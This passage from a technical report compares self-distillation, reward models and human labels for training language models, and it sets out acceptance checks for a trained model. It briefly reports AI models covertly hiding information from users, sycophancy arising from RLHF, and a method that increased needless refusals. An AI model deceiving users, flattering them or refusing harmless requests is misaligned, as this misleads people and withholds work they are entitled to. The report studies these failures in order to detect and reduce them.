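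OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) goes further in replacing human labels on answers. A model sees the relevant safety rules and writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model, which also sees the rules, filters these responses. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on the responses that pass, without the rules in the prompt, then uses the judge's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. People still write the rules, and each training prompt comes with a safety category. OpenAI and Apollo Research later applied the same approach to covert behaviour, such as deliberately hiding information from a user. The behaviour became much rarer but did not disappear.

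Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI, had a model criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution for Claude. Anthropic said it uses the document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible responses. Training on those examples without the constitution in the prompt would be context distillation, while training on the rankings would be closer to RLHF with a model as the rater. These are inferences, because the announcement doesn't specify the training losses.

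Africa and Mani note that the published training methods for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 also select among a model's own answers. None of this shows that a leading developer relies on self-distillation alone.

### Choosing between self-distillation, a reward model and labels

The evidence supports the following order of decisions:

1. **Look for better behaviour to copy.** Test whether some condition corrects most of the failures without spoiling many good answers. If none does, the developer needs demonstrations, labels or a stronger model.
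2. **Use self-distillation instead of a reward model when the condition defines the goal.** Removing an irrelevant opinion is a good case, and so is making a model follow a system prompt that already works. The developer should be able to explain why the condition is better without judging each answer.
3. **Use self-distillation before a reward model when the teacher is good but not good enough.** A frozen teacher limits what the student can learn from it, while a reward can favour answers better than the teacher's. The reward has to measure something the developer trusts, such as whether a program passes its tests.
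4. **Use it after a reward model to repair a particular fault.** If a model that has become sycophantic through RLHF still answers well when the user's opinion is absent, it can learn from those answers.
5. **Get labels when the model's mistakes agree with each other.** This includes common misconceptions, and questions about whether a user's correction is valid. It also includes choices between values, where someone has to decide what the model should do. The number can be modest: EliCal needed only 1,000 labelled questions to correct much of the error in confidence based on agreement.

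Even a developer who trains without labels needs some for testing. Otherwise, a model that has become more consistent in its mistakes can look like a success.

### Acceptance checks for a trained model

A developer should set the limits for these checks before training, and should not use the test prompts to train the model or choose a checkpoint.

| Check | What to test | What counts as failure |
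|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | New prompts, including disguises and cues that training did not use | The fault is as common as before on any important kind of prompt |
| Opposite error | Harmless requests that look harmful, and valid corrections from users | The model rejects more of them than the limit allows |
| Untouched behaviours | Reasoning, knowledge, answer length and variety | A loss exceeds both the agreed limit and the usual variation between runs |
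| Calibration | Stated confidence on labelled questions, including common misconceptions | ECE rises or AUROC falls by more than sampling error |
| Independent judge | A sample marked by people, or by a model that had no part in training | The improvement disappears or reverses |
| Retest after each round | All the other checks, with the original model as the baseline | Any check fails, even if little has changed since the previous round |

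The first check needs a large sample if failures are dangerous. A model that gives no harmful answers to 300 randomly chosen requests could still fail on about 1% of such requests, at the 95% confidence level. The result applies only to requests like those in the sample, and someone looking for a jailbreak will not choose requests at random.

Developers should check for needless refusals as carefully as for harmful answers, because OPSA increased needless refusals on average in all five models that Fu and colleagues trained. Liu and colleagues found with EOPSA's teacher that refusal instructions can also change a model's style, so a developer should read a sample of ordinary answers even if the benchmark scores have not changed.

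The retest has to compare the new model with the original because harmful changes can be too small to notice in one round. In the earlier example, where compliance starts at 1% and grows each round, the expected number of harmful answers on a test of 440 requests rises from about four to seven after the first round, which could easily be chance. After three rounds it is about 19, which is a clear failure, even though the increase might not be significant in any single round.
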